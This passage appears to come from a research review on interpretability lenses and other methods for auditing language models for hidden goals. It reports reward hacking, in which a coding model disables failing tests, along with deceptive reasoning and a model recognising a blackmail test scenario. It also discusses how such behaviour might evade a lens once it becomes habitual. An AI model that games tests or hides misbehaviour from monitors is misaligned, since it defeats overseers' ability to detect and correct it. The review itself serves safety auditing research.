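The researchers describe the tasks that survived the ablation as automatic, and suggest that a model needs these directions when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt calls for. But they can't predict whether a new task will need them, and difficulty is a poor guide. The exam questions, which let the model choose from a list of answers, survived the ablation, but the trivia questions, which required it to produce the answer itself, did not, even though both can require a single fact.

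The ablation may also have been too weak to show that the surviving tasks don't use J-lens words at all. It removed only ten directions, though about 25 are typically active, and it was designed to spare any word the model was already likely to output. On a multiple-choice question, this would usually include the letter of the answer. The line-break experiment is more convincing because the relevant words were absent before any ablation.

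Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad behaviour a model has practised enough might become automatic, like breaking a line at the right width, and run without appearing in the lens. A coding model that has often been rewarded for disabling failing tests might do so by habit, without needing to represent "cheat". Deciding which lie a particular user would believe seems more likely to require the kind of flexible reasoning that the lens can show.

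Nobody has shown that a real misbehaviour can become so automatic that a lens no longer detects it. In the reward-hacking model organism discussed earlier, deception words became more common as the model practised cheating, though they should have become rarer if the cheating was becoming automatic. Safety training did weaken the internal signal in the same model, but the model's behaviour improved at the same time, so this doesn't show whether training could remove the signal and leave the misbehaviour. A direct test would be to reward the same shortcut for much longer, saving versions of the model along the way, and check whether the deception words fade while the shortcut remains.

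### When an auditor cannot see inside

To use a lens, an auditor must be able to read the model's internal states. Outside auditors often have access only to an API, which returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

Those probabilities contain some information that the text doesn't. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested probes that could see only the 20 highest scores for each answer, as many APIs allow. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of these probes identified the object's colour 48% of the time, compared with 12% by chance, but did only slightly better than chance at detecting an unmentioned person. In a separate test on two tasks, the researchers beat chance with as few as 100 queries, and accuracy levelled off at around 5,000. But training such a probe requires examples with known answers, which are much harder to get for hidden goals than for colours.

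Another possibility is to study an open model as a stand-in. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested when this is justified, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. In their main test, the models answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to read. For each question, the researchers calculated how strongly the model favoured "yes":

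$$\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much $\ell$ changed. The change measures how much the answer depends on that sentence, and computing it requires only the probabilities that an API may return. To compare two models, they used $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's explains.

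For pairs of one open and one closed model, the median $r^2$ was 0.669 for the answers but only 0.404 for the effects of removing sentences. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which parts of the text supported it. Both values varied widely between pairs, from 0.097 to 0.845 for the answers and from 0.031 to 0.555 for the effects of removing sentences.

For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, $r^2$ for their answers was 0.66 over all the questions, but when Chlenski and colleagues split the questions by correct answer, it fell to 0.42 for "true" and 0.35 for "false". Much of the overall agreement therefore came from both models choosing the same answer, rather than from sharing finer differences in confidence. On questions that both models answered correctly, they agreed more about the effects of sentences than about the strength of the answer.

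The comparisons among open models are more relevant to a lens because they include internal states. When the researchers removed a sentence, the distance the final state moved was usually strongly correlated between two models (median $r^2$ of 0.843). The correlation was much weaker for how closely the movement aligned with the direction that separates "yes" from "no" (0.201). The second result is less encouraging for a lens, which works by reading directions. Attention patterns were very similar across open models (median of 0.904), but an open model's attention was almost useless for predicting which sentences mattered to a closed model (0.001 with the simplest way of averaging attention).

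The study didn't test lens readouts, and models might agree more on intermediate concepts in simple factual questions. But an open stand-in is least useful for finding hidden goals. If a closed model acquired a goal from its own training, there is no reason to expect that goal in another company's model, even if the two models give very similar answers. The Claude and GPT-5 families don't return token probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues couldn't include them even in the comparison of answers.

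### What other methods add

An auditor with internal access can use other methods to find some of what the lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues compare the main ones by what they can express, what resources they need and how closely they are tied to the model's computation.

| Method | Gap that it covers | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A chosen property that doesn't appear as a word, such as tense | Cheap to train, but each property needs its own labelled examples | Can find information that the model never uses |
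| Sparse autoencoder | Patterns that nobody specified in advance, including those outside the word directions | Expensive to train, and someone then has to interpret each feature | A feature can mix ideas that should be separate, and its label can be wrong |
| Natural-language description | Longer concepts and the relations between them | Usually the most expensive, often with extra models to train | Can describe things that aren't in the state |

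A probe is the natural choice when an auditor already has a specific worry and can collect examples of it. For instance, an auditor could train a probe to detect when a model is disabling tests, using transcripts where it did and didn't, even if the word "cheat" never appears in the lens's output. The examples need to come from varied tasks, or the probe may only learn to recognise the kind of code they contain.

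An SAE is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, and a lens can help interpret its features. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the direction of one feature in Sonnet 4.5, the top words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature was most active on passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the Hubble constant, so an auditor who saw only those passages might have labelled it "technical writing". It also responded to hoax science papers and to the blackmail test. With the feature suppressed, the model said that the blackmail scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50.

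Natural-language descriptions can express a plan such as "send the customer's file to a competitor" in full, but they may also include details that the describing model made up. Because the two models in a natural-language autoencoder train together, they can come to rely on false statements that help rebuild the state. The researchers suspect that the oracle lens is less prone to this because the model that converts its phrases into directions stays fixed while the oracle learns. However, the oracle lens captures considerably less of each state.

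A second method makes an empty result more informative only if it can catch plans the first misses. In the earlier example, suppose a lens and a probe each miss half of hidden plans. If their misses are independent, together they will miss only a quarter, and finding nothing with either will lower the chance of a plan from 10% to about 3%. If they miss the same plans, the chance falls only to about 5%, the same as with one method. The auditor can estimate the overlap by running both on model organisms, preferably including some that have practised a bad behaviour for a long time.
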